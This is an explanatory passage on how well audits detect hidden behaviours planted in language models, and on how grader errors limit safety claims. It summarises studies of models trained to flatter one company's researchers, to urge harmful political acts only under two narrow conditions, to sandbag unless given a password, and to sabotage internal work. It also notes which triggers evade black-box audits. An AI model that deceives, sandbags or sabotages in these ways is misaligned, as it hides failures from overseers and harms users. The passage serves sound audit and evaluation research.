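In a larger sample, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and had an automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, make ten guesses about each model. It was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which wrote many different openings for the model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models but did worse overall than the best tools that used only outputs. On the hardest models to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2%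 across all tools.

One model in *AuditBench* gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that used activations helped. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. It worked because the imaginary users often said they worked at Anthropic, which exposed the condition and let the investigator test it directly.

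*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) is the clearest test of a behaviour with two conditions. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of a Qwen model to encourage harmful political acts only if the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations when both conditions were present, and in at most 2.5% when only one was.

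Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models without using their weights. All five had a detection rate of 0% when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if they knew about the extreme views. When the auditor knew the name, detection rates on the three models ranged from 0 to 17%. Each rate came from only 30 answers, so a 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%. Still, knowing one of the two conditions was seldom enough to expose the behaviour.

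Auditors at the UK AI Security Institute misclassified four of five models despite having access to the models' internals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained the five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had 160 hours to identify the underperforming models by prompting all five and examining their activations. It missed one of the two and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

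The auditors then had another 80 hours, when they could also retrain the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so it was more useful for removing the hidden behaviour than for proving it was there.

An exercise at Anthropic had a better result. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of five models, three trained to sabotage work mainly when used inside the company and two harmless. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who read the most suspicious ones classified all five models correctly within two hours. The average scores alone would have exposed only one saboteur, because other kinds of misbehaviour masked the sabotage.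 The saboteurs were relatively easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide.

Internal access can still reveal what a model's outputs conceal. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing the user's gender even though its activations clearly indicated it. But the auditors already knew what kind of secret to look for. Across these exercises, knowing part of the condition or seeing the training data generally helped auditors more than having the weights.

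The success rates also show that a clean audit may be only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that finds 35.5% of such behaviours and never flags a model without one. A clean result lowers the chance to 39%, or to 30% if the method finds 58%. Repeating the audit helps only if a new attempt could find what the last one missed, and auditors with similar habits may miss the same things.

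### How grader errors hide rare failures

Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. In the 300,000 random tests that the five-setting failure requires, the tester should expect about three real failures and 3,000 false alarms. About one flag in a thousand would be real, and a person spending a minute on each would need about 50 hours to check them all.

Comparing two models' failure rates still requires many answers when failures are rare and the grader makes mistakes. If one model fails on 0.01% of inputs and another never fails, a grader with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 1.01% of the first model's answers and 1.00% of the second's. Detecting that difference at two standard errors requires about eight million answers from each model.

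Repeating the flagged tests takes less work than having people read every flagged answer. If the grader made a random mistake, it will probably not flag the same combination again, whereas a combination that really causes failures 40% of the time will soon cause another. Repeating the tests won't expose a mistake the grader makes consistently, such as treating every quotation from a crime novel as harmful advice, so people still have to read the answers that keep being flagged.

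Lamerton and Roger checked their grader against 50 conversations they had labelled by hand. Its labels matched theirs on 45, and all five disagreements were false alarms, so they reviewed every flagged answer in the five questioning methods before calculating detection rates. In a separate automated audit in which the auditor knew both conditions, a person reading the transcripts found the planted behaviour in 40% of those from the smallest trained model. But 70% of transcripts from the same model without the training also seemed to show it. Without that comparison, the 40% would have looked like a successful detection.

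The automated auditor in Liu and Yang's study of stroke models had a similar problem. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% of these failed the check. Most of those that failed described a real but small feature of the model, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in it at all. On models with no planted flaw, the auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs. When it found a planted flaw, that flaw nearly always came first in its list, so a person could start there.

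The upper limit on the failure rate is higher if the grader misses some failures. If it catches only 80% of harmful answers, 3,000 clean results limit the failure rate to about 0.125% (0.1% ÷ 0.8). This correction assumes that the grader misses harmful answers at the same rate under all conditions. If it can't read a certain encoding, it may pass every harmful answer written that way, and then no number of clean results can limit the rate of those failures.

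### What an audit claim should include

A claim that an auditor found no failures means little without a description of the search. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance and tying each result to one version of a model. For each attack result in the survey, they recorded the target, the grader, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. An auditor who tests combined perturbations also has to report which perturbations they used and how many they combined at a time.

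This table sets out an imaginary claim about a chatbot.

| Element | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Factors | twelve named perturbations, covering prompts, language and sampling |
| Values | each one off, or on in a single fixed form |
| Strength | every group of up to three, with the others off (299 configurations) |
| Repeats | 300 newly drawn harmful requests per configuration, one answer to each |
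| Grader error | caught 80% of harmful answers in a sample labelled by people, who also reviewed every flag |
| Adversary's effort | three separate teams, 100 hours each, without the weights; they found six of ten planted failures in other models |
| Version and assembly | exact weights, number format, system prompt, filters and test dates, with the model version recorded for every answer |

If the auditor confirmed no failures in any of the 89,700 answers, the 300 answers from each configuration put its failure rate at no more than about 1.0%, or 1.2% after allowing for the grader's misses. The average rate across all configurations is below about 0.004%, provided the auditor drew new requests for each one. If the auditor reused the same 300 requests in every configuration, the results would be closely related, and the auditor might know the average no more precisely than the rate in a single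 configuration.

The claim does not cover combinations of four perturbations, other forms of the twelve perturbations, or perturbations missing from the list. The teams' work provides some evidence about these cases, but it is fairly weak because the teams missed four of the ten planted failures. The claim no longer holds once the developer changes the weights, the system prompt or a filter, and unrecorded version changes during the test could make it invalid from the start.

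Some researchers already report results in this bounded form. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents behave when evidence is missing, lists the important pieces of evidence for each task and removes them in every possible combination. A task counts as having "no observed failure" only if the agent did nothing unsafe in any of those combinations. The benchmark separately scores whether the agent completed its legitimate work, because an agent that never acts would also do nothing unsafe.

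Developers often leave out much simpler information. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm-rate result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests. For harms so rare that no feasible number of tests would be enough, Kaur recommends that developers say plainly that clean results can't establish safety, and name the other evidence they rely on.
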